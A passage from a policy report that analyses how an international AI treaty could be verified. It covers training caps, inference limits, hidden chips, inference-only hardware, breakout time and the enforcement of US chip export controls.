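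The most expensive Erdős solution cost $1,384, which would buy about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP at MIRI's price of about a million dollars for 10²⁴ FLOP. That is roughly 1/700 of the training cap. At the speed assumed earlier, the 16 H100s that MIRI's agreement leaves unmonitored could perform that much computation in two days, or in about three weeks if inference used the chips only a tenth as efficiently. Their combined memory of 1,280 GB could hold a model with about a trillion parameters at one byte each, but OpenAI has not published Astra's size, so Astra might not fit.

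The same hardware is also becoming more useful. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing supported about 1.8 times as much agent work.

Heavy inference limits what a small hidden site can do. If a model needs 100 times as much computing per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Sixteen chips could not replace the staff of a large laboratory. A violator who wanted that much research would need a bigger site or many small ones, which inspectors would be more likely to find. A violator who needs good answers to only a few questions is more worrying. Ord's example is someone seeking information for a chemical or biological weapon.

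### What a treaty could still control

MIRI's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training existing models is strict compared with current practice. Ord reports that xAI used about 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times that limit, to post-train Grok 4, without an obvious large improvement.

Smaller training runs may matter more, because teaching a model to use extra inference well can take very little training, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes. Ord has estimated from OpenAI's charts that reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers, would need 10,000 times as much computing to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. If so, the cap would block the less efficient route, reinforcement learning, and leave inference open. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that it is hard to draw strong conclusions from those charts, because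 they have few data points and no numbers on the computing axis.

The limit would also be hard to enforce on small clusters. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²³ FLOP in about five months, and a developer could split the work into several runs unless the rules required their compute to be counted together.

Screening software would address inference directly by examining the requests people send to a model, the tools it uses and its answers, and flagging prohibited work such as AI research. AI companies already screen for other kinds of misuse, so Scher expects little trouble in adding a category for prohibited work. He thinks it would be much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening covered everything. Users or models could also disguise what they were doing, and software that reads every request would intrude on privacy far more than checks on training runs.

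Chips could instead be designed to run only models on an approved list. The closest precedent is copy protection on films and music, which Scher says has a poor record.

Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. Major providers already use the basic technology for 15 of them, but none was adequate against a capable state running the model itself. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five, so the individual scores are somewhat subjective. The overall result is still bad for a treaty, because a government breaking the rules would control both the model and the software meant to restrain it. These tools are better suited to helping governments police their own companies and customers.

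None of these controls reaches hidden chips, and Scher concludes that screening would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

Protecting the model's parameters, or weights, avoids that problem, since a hidden cluster can't run a model its owner doesn't have. Ord expects heavy inference to make stolen weights less valuable to a thief who wants to serve many customers, because the thief would still have to pay for the computing. That bill would not deter a thief with only a few important tasks. Barnett and colleagues say that weight security still needs significant work before real-world use, but that governments could limit the publication of new models without new technology.

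A well-funded state could probably get past a company's security, and it could also break the rules with a model developed on its own territory. Securing model weights would therefore be most useful for keeping dangerous models from private groups and from countries that cannot build their own. Against the United States or China, it would help only if inspectors could confirm that no copies had left the declared sites, and a copy is much easier to hide than a chip.

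## Is a total training halt easier to verify than a graduated cap?

Because a training cap leaves so much uncontrolled, governments might prefer a stricter and simpler rule, such as banning all training or even switching off every AI chip. Inspectors would then have no training runs to measure, and negotiators would not have to agree on a compute limit that better algorithms would soon make obsolete.

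The table compares two kinds of halt with the lowest and highest caps in the published plans. The cluster sizes in the last column are based on a violator running the chips for a year at the speed assumed earlier in this report.

| Regime | Known chips | New chips | Hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips off | Confirm that the machines have no power | Stop production, or lock new chips away | Find any cluster that could train a dangerous model |
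| Training banned, inference allowed | Show that every job is inference on an existing model | Track each chip, or make only chips that cannot train | The same search |
| Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | Measure each run, and check that nobody has split one into parts | Track each chip | Find clusters of about 60 chips |
| Cap of 10²⁷ FLOP | Measure only the largest runs | Track each chip, but tolerate small losses | Find clusters of about 60,000 chips, or networks of smaller ones |

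In practice, a halt is hard to distinguish from a low cap. A ban on all training would cover a student training a small model for homework, so a halt has to define which training it forbids, usually with a FLOP threshold. The agreement that Scher and colleagues call a halt, for example, sets a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would still have to measure training runs, except at sites where all training is banned.

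### Switching the chips off

An idle data center is the easiest kind to inspect. A site with 100,000 H100s draws 100 to 130 MW when busy, but with the chips off it needs little power beyond lighting and alarms. Secretly running a thousand chips would add about 1 MW. That is about 1 percent of the busy site's load and could fall within the measurement error, but it would be most of the idle site's load. Inspectors could also disconnect the power supply, seal the halls and return to check the seals.

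A shutdown avoids most of the spying problem that Daley describes, because inspectors don't need to see code, job records or staff messages. A rival can't learn how a laboratory trains its models from a meter that reads almost zero.

Shutting down AI chips also needs no new equipment. The AI Futures Project thinks that if governments agreed to an international pause without preparing for it, each might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips for a time. With preparation, they could instead modify data centers so that the chips could run models but not train them. A shutdown could therefore keep an agreement in force while engineers installed better checks.

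Ma and Forzani consider a full shutdown too drastic because it would disrupt other work on the same systems. It would also end a large business. Anthropic alone reportedly earned more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). A pause that stopped only the development of new models would be much cheaper. In September, Nvidia's shares fell 3 percent and Intel's 6 percent after AI executives called for a slowdown, but analysts told the newspaper that companies could keep serving customers with their current models. One analyst expected no material slowdown in growth.

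### Letting existing models run

If governments allow inference during a halt, inspectors again have to find out what the chips are doing. A ban on training makes this easier than a cap does, because power meters work best at sites that have declared no training. But part of training is itself inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers before the developer adjusts its parameters, so a company could generate the answers during a halt and save them for training later.

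If a model could do prohibited research, inspectors would also need to screen AI activities to find the dangerous ones. Otherwise, they could verify a training ban perfectly and still miss that research, which would be the main threat. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's treaty, Scher acknowledged that it is hard to distinguish dangerous activities from benign ones.

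In the AI Futures Project's simplest pause, all running compute serves outside customers and the rest stays idle. Inspectors would have fewer judgments to make, because they could treat any internal job as a violation without deciding whether it was safety or capability research. Companies could keep earning money from their customers.

The weak point would then be customer-generated data, because auditors would also have to check that the company was not training on it. The AI Futures Project accepts that, under the rule, staff would keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

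*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how auditors could check such allocations. A company would log the chip-hours and user of every job. For inference jobs, it would also log the model and whether the output was used in training. It would convert the hours on different chips into one unit, sort the jobs with help from AI and human reviewers, and estimate how much compute was idle because of spares, downtime or newly installed racks. It might publish the totals every two weeks for an outside auditor to verify. Dean and Larsen argue that companies under strong pressure to cheat could defeat this basic method, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

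An error of that size matters much more for a halt than for a slowdown. In Dean and Larsen's example, pacing cuts capability research's share of compute from 66 percent to 20 percent. A company that hid another 6 percent would still have cut this research by more than half. A halt permits none of this research, so the whole 6 percent would be a violation. If the error is a share of total compute, a company with a million H100-equivalents could hide the work of 60,000, enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in just over a year. Dean and Larsen designed the method for companies, and a state might be able to hide more.

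### Hidden chips and the reward for cheating

A hidden cluster looks the same from above and uses the same amount of power whichever rule it breaks. A complete shutdown might make violations slightly easier to detect, because nobody would have a lawful reason to buy spare parts for AI chips. But ordinary data centers, smelters and cold-storage warehouses would still cause false alarms. A halt may also make smaller runs illegal without making them easier to find. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a forum post introducing *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every policy has a point at which enforcement fails.

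A halt also makes cheating more attractive, because a secret project can overtake laboratories that have stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that compute keeps growing even when everyone complies with a pause, so a secret project could catch up with the halted laboratories sooner. Under a cap of 10²⁷, the declared laboratories could keep improving their methods and smaller models, so a violator would gain a smaller advantage.

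A stricter rule is also likely to attract fewer countries. Inspectors have no right to enter data centers in countries that refuse to sign, so each refusal adds to the compute that monitors must track from outside. If a total halt led several countries with large chip stocks to stay out, easier inspections elsewhere would not make up for the loss of access to those chips.

### The hardwired pause

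More than two dozen researchers proposed a way to reduce these costs in a working paper in early October 2026. They include the statistician William Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen, all at UC Berkeley. Their "hardwired pause" would stop frontier training for about ten years while existing models kept running. They assume the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other is doing so.

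Factories would switch from making chips that can train new frontier models to making inference-only chips. Once those were available in large numbers, governments would phase out the old chips. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue in Mint that states could then keep the economic benefits of AI without the dangers of further training.

Training needs some operations that inference does not. In an interview with Nautilus, Holliday said that an inference-only chip would restrict those operations and specialize in the ones that inference needs. Governments could also limit the chips to running approved models. Some versions would build one model's design and parameters into the circuits. Such a chip could not train the model, because training changes the parameters.

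Chips with a single model hardwired into them already exist, but they are not very attractive to buyers because new models soon replace old ones. A pause would remove that drawback, but it would also create a new risk. If someone discovered a dangerous ability in a hardwired model, its owner could not train the ability away and would have to filter the model's answers, switch the chips off or replace them.

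### From watching chips to watching factories

Inference-only chips would greatly reduce the need to watch what each chip does. Krueger (2026), a University of Montreal AI researcher who also co-wrote the working paper, argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that these chips could not advance the frontier even if stolen or smuggled. Monitors would still have to make sure factories were not producing any other kind of AI chip.

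Chip manufacturing is a better place to look for violations, because a chip factory is much harder to hide than a data center, as *We need a hardware moratorium now* points out. One of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship, and its mirrors come from a single German company, Zeiss. *AI breakout time* adds that authorities can trace a $400 million sale much more easily than a $40,000 one. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. They also find that controlling the supply chain, unlike searching for hidden sites, does not fundamentally fail below any particular cluster size.

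The advantage could disappear if someone invented a way to make AI chips without enormous factories, a possibility that *The Closing Window* (2026) calls speculative. It could also disappear if a country built its own complete supply chain. Fithian thinks China has come closest but is still not very close, since it can build only the second-best type of lithography machine and needs other components from abroad.

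Inspectors would still have to judge whether a chip sold as inference-only really can't be used for training, which is technically difficult. But they could examine a design once and then check that the factory was following it, instead of judging every job on millions of chips. They would have to consider how a state's engineers might misuse large numbers of the chips together. Even chips that worked as intended could generate training data for a hidden cluster, reducing the number of chips that cluster needed.

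### Before the old chips are gone

The hardwired pause could not begin with inference-only chips alone. If the world's stock grew from 20 million to 50 million H100-equivalents during 2026, manufacturers added about 30 million that year. At that pace, replacing the whole stock would take 20 months, plus the time to design the new chips and convert production. More efficient inference chips could shorten the wait, since fewer would do the same work.

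Until then, governments would have to register the old chips and verify that nobody was training on them, which would involve all the difficulties of a training ban that allows inference. Fithian says the tools for this are still in development and will probably take time to become reliable. He is optimistic because only a very large violation would matter. Training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and he says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

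Fithian's argument does not quite show that the hardwired pause is easier to verify than a low cap, because monitors would only have to catch violations about the size of the highest cap. At the speed assumed for H100s, 100,000 chips would perform 5 to 8 × 10²⁶ operations in four to six months, and newer chips would perform more. The same argument could support an agreement with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but not a halt or a cap that had to catch runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

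The phase-out also depends on finding the old chips. Krueger says the researchers' analysis suggests that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of them. Fithian points to the records that expensive equipment leaves. For instance, a business that buys $10 million worth of computers will report them to the American tax authorities because it would otherwise lose large tax savings. This is a good reason to expect honest reports from companies, but the incentive would not apply to a government that wanted to keep its own chips out of a treaty.

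Even if the 99.9 percent figure is right, the remaining 0.1 percent of 50 million H100-equivalents would be 50,000. A violator that gathered them all could repeat Astra's training in 8 to 12 months if Astra's chips were no faster than H100s. The missing chips would more likely have many owners, and Astra's chips were probably faster than H100s. But governments would still need other evidence to rule out a secret run of that size, and Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday themselves warn that the pause might not last without a sufficiently comprehensive census.

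### What "a decade or more" depends on

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say the pause could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. They estimate that training a model significantly beyond Astra's scale would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years.

Suppose when the pause begins, training a dangerous model would take 300,000 chips running for a year. If a violator has hidden 50,000 chips, the safety margin is a factor of six. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the margin lasts ln(6) / ln(r) years. The table also shows the case where governments find 99.99 percent of the chips, which leaves 5,000 hidden and a margin of 60.

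| Yearly gain in training efficiency | 50,000 hidden chips | 5,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 6x | 1 year | 2.3 years |
| 3x | 1.6 years | 3.7 years |
| 1.4x | 5 years | 12 years |
| 1.1x | More than 15 years | More than 35 years |

The first two rates are the earlier estimates for advancing the frontier. The other two show how far the 3x rate might fall if research effort dropped to a tenth and progress scaled with either the square root of effort or effort itself. On these assumptions, a pause could last a decade only if algorithmic research slowed drastically, and in the 1.4x case governments would also have to find more than 99.9 percent of the chips. At 3x, a census that missed a tenth as many chips would add only about two years.

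The hardwired pause would probably slow research by itself, because most researchers would lose the means to test new training methods at a large scale as the old chips disappeared. But small experiments could continue on a handful of hidden chips. The proposal also includes "scientific preserves" under international control, where training-capable chips could run declared and transparent research. That openness would help inspectors, but a violator could also use any better training methods the research produced. The preserves would therefore need limits on what they study as well as on their chips.

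The pause would also have to keep political support. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday worry that governments may lack the patience, and that the companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them. Countries without a frontier developer could be reluctant to join because they would have to buy AI from those companies for ten years. But governments would know that breaking the agreement might bring a short-term gain and then lose them everything they had gained from cooperation.

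### The tasks a halt makes easier

At declared sites, a complete shutdown is much easier to verify than any cap, and it is the only one of the four regimes that governments could check well with equipment they already have. A training ban that allows inference is also easier to check than a cap of 10²⁴, because inspectors don't have to measure small lawful runs or work out whether several of them belong together. It is only slightly easier to check than a cap of 10²⁷, because rough accounting is already enough to check compliance with that cap at a single site, and a violator can hide illegal training among permitted inference nearly as easily as among permitted training.

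A halt makes new chips easier to monitor because their production can stop. Laboratories under a cap still need chips capable of training, so factories must keep making them and monitors must track each one. Under a halt, those chips have no lawful use outside a few research sites, and any factory still making them in large numbers is breaking the rules.

A halt gives no comparable help in finding hidden chips, and it makes the consequences of missing them worse. It is therefore most useful as a first step, when governments have few working verification tools and can shut down sites faster than they can learn to monitor them. The longer governments keep chips idle instead of removing them, the more compute will be ready for a race if the agreement ends.

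## How early must a violation be found?

A treaty can survive a secret project if governments find it early enough. Breakout time is how long a violator needs to reach a prohibited capability after starting a violation. Detection protects the treaty only if governments can find the project and respond in less than the breakout time. If the breakout time is 12 months, and governments need three months to confirm a report and act on it, inspectors have nine months to find the project.

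The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the country's uranium and centrifuges so that it would need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb. Negotiators of an AI agreement could likewise estimate how much time governments need to respond to a violation, then work out how many chips a violator could safely have.

### The odds of staying hidden

If inspectors have the same independent chance p of discovering a project each month, the project stays hidden for n months with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

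| Monthly chance of discovery | Still hidden after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 54% | 29% |
| 10% | 53% | 28% | 8% |
| 20% | 26% | 7% | 0.5% |

A slow response gives the violator more time to finish. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of detecting a violation each month, a project that needs a year has a 28 percent chance of success if governments can stop it at once, but 39 percent if they need three months. To limit the violator's chance of success to 10 percent, even with an instant response, inspectors would need a monthly detection rate of about 17 percent for a project that takes a year and 32 percent for one that takes six months.

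In practice, the chances of discovery in different months are unlikely to be independent, because a project that was well hidden in March is probably still well hidden in April. Suppose half of all projects are careless, with a 19 percent chance of discovery each month, and half are careful, with a 1 percent chance. The average chance in the first month is 10 percent, but 48 percent of projects survive the year undiscovered, compared with 28 percent if every project had a 10 percent chance each month. Some of the disguised training runs in the power-meter tests by Kimpson and colleagues were also persistently hard to catch.

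The chance of detection may also change over time. A project is probably easiest to detect while it is buying chips and hiring staff, and a first clue would make intelligence agencies look harder. But a government that plans to cheat will choose the best hiding place it can find, so an average over past violations would probably overstate the chance of catching it.

### Breakout gets shorter during a pause

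*Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper by the Texas A&M economist Li Gan, models how breakout time can shrink while everyone complies. In its scenario, a leading country and a follower both stop developing AI once the leader has a system that automates machine learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower is six months behind.

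The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader's methods. In the simplest version, its own research moves at a constant speed a, copying closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month, and the gap is G when the leader stops. The follower then catches up after ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months. Copying slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy, so a six-month lead can last longer than six months. Gan sets the values so that this lead lasts 12 months, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project. Copying then accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

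The full model also includes growth in computing power, which doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so after a year the same share of compute supports research twice as fast. Compute keeps growing during the pause, even though research stops. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. If it complies for a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and if it complies for two years, it needs 5.7, although the gap between the countries' models has not changed. Inspectors who take ten months to find a violation would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

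### What deterrence costs

Gan then asks how long both countries would keep paying for monitoring. The model gives each country 2.5 points if both comply, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. A country that cheats and gets away with it receives 3.2. If monitors catch it in time, its rival restarts development and the cheater receives only 1.0, as in a race.

At these values, a 32 percent chance of being caught in time makes cheating no better than complying. A discovery rate of only about 3 percent a month produces that chance over 12 months. But monitoring at this level may do little to stop a reckless government, even if it deters a rational one, because a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

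Each country gains 1.5 points from cooperating instead of racing, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. As breakout time gets shorter, monitors have to find violations faster, which costs more. When catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, monitoring costs the full 1.5 points. In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months.

| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation holds |
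|---|---|
| None (main example) | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |
| Both verifiably do equal safety research | 25.5 |

Each month of delay in responding shortens the agreement by about four months. Governments might therefore gain as much from agreeing in advance how to respond to a violation as from better instruments.

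The dates deserve little weight. Gan calls the national payoffs illustrative and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The main example also assumes lower risks of catastrophe than the scenario it is based on. With the scenario's risks, a country would at first rather keep waiting than restart a race, so its threat to respond would not be credible. Cooperation would then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The model also leaves out false alarms. It treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, even though the leader would still reach the final milestone first if it waited out the three-year pause.

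The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. Doubling the time that full-speed development takes, from 18 to 36 months, moves the end of cooperation only from month 18.9 to 19.1. The more serious limitation for MIRI's purposes is that the response to a violation is to restart development, which recovers a country's position but does not prevent superintelligence. A treaty meant to prevent superintelligence would have to find the violation early enough to stop the violator.

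### Five years at Plan A's ceiling

Plan A would hold AI at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in the main example. Gan models a three-year pause at an earlier stage of development. Gan gives no end date for Plan A, but one of the formulas allows a rough estimate.

Suppose two equal countries stop at the same level, and a secret advance becomes decisive once it covers progress that originally took 12 months at full speed. After d months of pause, that advance takes (12 / ln 2) × ln(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months, which is 12 months at the start, 3.9 months after two years and about 16 days after five. These figures assume that compute grows fourfold a year. If it grew 2.5-fold, as the computing power of chip sales recently has, the five-year figure would be about six weeks. In either case, inspectors who need months to find a violation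 could not protect the last years of such a pause.

The formula is too pessimistic about a project that has only hidden chips, because it assumes the violator can use a growing national stock of compute. Plan A's joint control of chip production is meant to stop the hidden stock from growing. If it works, a hidden project can speed up only through better algorithms, better models or stolen methods.

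The estimate is more relevant to a government that suddenly turns its declared data centers back to training. Inspectors would probably notice within days, but by 2040 they might have only days or weeks to respond. Plan A would therefore need chips that cannot quickly return to training, or a limit on how many chips governments add after 2035. *Agreements Have a Clock* also suggests making the detection standard stricter during the pause, or scheduling the restart earlier.

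### A higher ceiling leaves less time

Pausing at a more advanced level also shortens breakout, even if the permitted models are harmless. In Gan's model, the second half of the capability range takes only three of the 18 months, because better models speed up research and compute keeps growing. A violator starting from the midpoint would therefore have far less left to do than one starting from the bottom. At Plan A's ceiling, research in Gan's model runs ten times as fast as at the start with the same compute.

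Negotiators who ask only whether a model is dangerous would therefore tend to set the ceiling too high. They also need to know how long a well-funded team would take to turn that model into a dangerous one. If their estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, they would have to set the ceiling where they expect breakout to take three years to be reasonably sure it would take at least one.

Governments could find it hard to lower the ceiling later. *The Closing Window*, by MIRI's Peter Barnett, explains that nobody can yet verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Developers usually spread copies across many chips during training and save many intermediate versions. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary storage drive. A government could delete every copy of a model and still be unable to prove it. If a ceiling proved too high,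 reducing the number of chips would be a more dependable way to regain time than deleting models.

### Removing chips and factories

Breakout time depends on how many steps a violator still has to complete. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a MIRI research agenda, proposes estimating it separately for secret data centers and secret chip production. The agenda suggests dismantling the compute supply chain as one way to lengthen breakout time, but doesn't estimate how much time that would gain.

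A violator that already had 100,000 H100s in a working data center could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in only about 230 days. If it had the chips but no data center, building one might add four months to a year. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build and that the fastest planned gigawatt site will take 12 months.

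Making the chips would take longer, especially if the factories were gone. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature, so a country that had to recreate the whole industry might need a decade or more, though that estimate is an inference from history. A country that kept its engineers, designs and older machines could be much faster. Barnett and Scher leave open whether chips from less advanced factories would perform slightly worse or five times worse.

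A long breakout would make even weak monitoring useful. If a violator needed ten years and inspectors had only a 2 percent chance of finding it each month, it would have a 9 percent chance of staying hidden, assuming independent months. Inspectors would also be looking for chip factories, which are much easier to find than small data centers. Barnett and colleagues propose using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a factory has shut down, and watching for the construction of new ones.

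But closing factories would not slow a violator that already had enough hidden chips. To gain a decade, governments would also have to find and remove nearly all chips capable of training. Dismantling the industry is therefore more useful for protecting a long halt than for starting one.

### Losing the option to act later

Breakout time can also shrink before governments agree on anything. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) lists 15 developments that could make it harder to restrain AI. Barnett rates five almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Six others would be difficult to reverse, and the remaining four could be undone.

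The spread of hardware is one of the difficult problems in detecting violations early. Most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centers, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Smuggled chips leave no formal sales records for investigators to follow. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips in advance, or refuse to let inspectors count those in military data centers. Untracked chips give a future violator a head start, because it doesn't have to spend time buying or making them.

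Automated AI research would also shorten breakout time, because a secret project would need fewer experts and could find better algorithms faster. This reduction might be permanent, since nobody could prove that a developer had deleted every copy of a model that does such research.

Barnett says there are no clear points of no return and recommends acting before clearer warnings arrive. Governments could require always-on location checks in new chips and sell chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept verification. They could restrict how many chips small buyers purchase directly, so that these buyers rent computing power from large data centers instead. They could also place permanent inspectors in AI companies, as the United States does at nuclear power plants.

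The argument for acting early sets no deadline and would apply equally well in any year. Governments still have to compare the drawbacks of each measure. Location checks would mainly burden chip makers and smugglers, while limits on small buyers would also strengthen the largest cloud companies.

### When the pause ends

A pause that ended all at once would release the computing power that had accumulated during it. In Gan's model, development that would have taken 18 months takes about 11 after a one-year pause and six and a half after a two-year pause. The same formula gives three and a half months after a three-year pause. Developers and regulators would have much less time to notice a problem with one model before a stronger one replaced it.

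Safety research during the pause could outweigh this danger. In the model, three years of mutual restraint with continued safety research lower the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 2.3 percent, even though development is faster afterward. But this result assumes that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other country's AI. A two-year pause leaves a 7 percent chance of catastrophe with that assumption and a 79 percent chance without it.

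Governments could also require a slower restart. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that after a one-year pause, a laboratory could follow its original schedule with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and devote most of the rest to safety. In one version of this policy, the calculated chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent.

The result depends on how much protection safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Safety research would have to be at least 57 percent as productive as in the model's main estimate to keep the monthly risk near 1 percent without delaying development by more than a year. Gan also considers only one laboratory with no rival. Two countries would each have to verify that the other was using only an eighth of its compute for research, so inspections would have to continue after the pause.

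A fixed end date could make the surge worse. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse can use its last months to get ready, for example by preparing data centers and training plans. Finke would instead raise a training cap in steps. If available compute had grown 64-fold during a three-year pause, raising the cap fourfold every six months would spread that increase over 18 months. Finke recommends that an organization created when the agreement begins set the conditions for relaxing it after a fixed initial period.

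A country may also leave early. Finke recommends four months' notice, because a country outside the agreement could build a large data center in that time and members would need to be free to respond. MIRI's agreement requires 12 months, which gives the remaining members more time to negotiate or prepare. The right notice period depends partly on whether the greater threat comes from outside the agreement or from a member. Neither period helps if a government starts training before it announces its withdrawal.

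## Can governments enforce the rules at home?

National authorities would handle most of a treaty's daily enforcement. *The Closing Window* describes an arrangement in which each state restrains its own developers and other states verify that it has done so. Each country would need officials to register chips, inspect companies, look for small sites, protect employees who report violations and take offenders to court.

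Of the eight published proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors and five protect whistleblowers, but only two include measures to detect illegal chip trading.

Low caps require the most work from national authorities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such caps to cost more to enforce because more people could break them. Foreign inspectors could visit a few hundred large data centers, but only a country's own police and regulators could keep track of everyone who might own more than 16 H100-equivalents.

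### Judging another country's enforcement

Each government would also have to judge whether its rival's authorities were enforcing the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments carry out each measure properly, and they don't cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

A country's enforcement might fail because its officials lack staff and skill, or because its leaders have told them to ignore violations. Both would lead to few prosecutions, so a rival would struggle to tell them apart. Many prosecutions could result from either good detective work or widespread cheating.

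Random checks by foreign inspectors could test whether national inspectors were competent. Suppose national inspectors had certified 1,000 sites and foreign inspectors revisited 50 of them at random. If one certificate in 20 was wrong, and a second visit always revealed the mistake, the foreign inspectors would have about a 93 percent chance of finding at least one. But these checks would reveal little about whether the government was sincere, because a government with a secret project would keep its site off the list. *The Closing Window* adds that even a state that honestly tracked all its chips would have to convince others that its military sites held no undeclared ones.

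No country has yet had to enforce an AI treaty. The closest evidence comes from laws governments already apply, especially American controls on chip exports.

### The chips that reached China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate amounts to about a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in five weeks if one owner had them all, but they probably went to many buyers.

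The estimate combines two methods. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say were smuggled or are unaccounted for, then adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases. The other estimates how many traders sell smuggled chips inside China and how many chips each one sells. The methods give central figures of 530,000 and 700,000.

The two methods' results agree, which is encouraging, but both methods depend on guesses. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have uncovered about a quarter of the smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. It bases this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

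Customs records provide some separate evidence of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips on that route alone.

Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In one, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates in March 2026. The Associated Press's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers and at least $510 million worth went to China. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026), and prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

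The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports an indictment's allegation that a contractor helped stage dummy servers and lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect machines that were already in China. The contractor has since pleaded guilty. A treaty's inspectors would therefore have to confirm that the machines at a site are real and match the registry, which takes longer than counting them.

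The prosecutions also came late. The alleged Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, nearly two and a half years before the charges. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* describes charges announced in October 2026 involving $300 million of servers that allegedly went to China in 2023 and 2024. Courts can punish smugglers and deter others, and one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. But cases this slow would not stop a training run that takes only months.

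Export controls are in one respect harder to enforce than a treaty would be, because China has no duty to help enforce American law. But many of the smuggled chips passed through American companies and allied countries before reaching China. Under a treaty, the same American officials would have to track chips through the same companies.

### The agency that enforces the controls

Those officials work for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a small part of the Commerce Department. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024. The bureau had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted bureau-wide planning in 2016.

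The Bureau of Industry and Security has asked for much more money, requesting $303 million and 830 positions in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Congress approved $235 million, according to Torres Trade Law, which reports that the agency wants $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027. The servers ordered in the Super Micro case alone cost more than ten times the agency's 2026 budget.

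BIS has fewer than 200 enforcement agents, about a dozen of them overseas, according to reporting by The Atlantic summarized in RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). The 2027 request would more than double that number by adding nearly 290. The Atlantic's sources also said that three or four agents at a time had been guarding Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, as The Daily Beast's *Top Trump Goon's Shocking Secret Bodyguard Move Exposed* recounts. The department called this a temporary response to credible threats.

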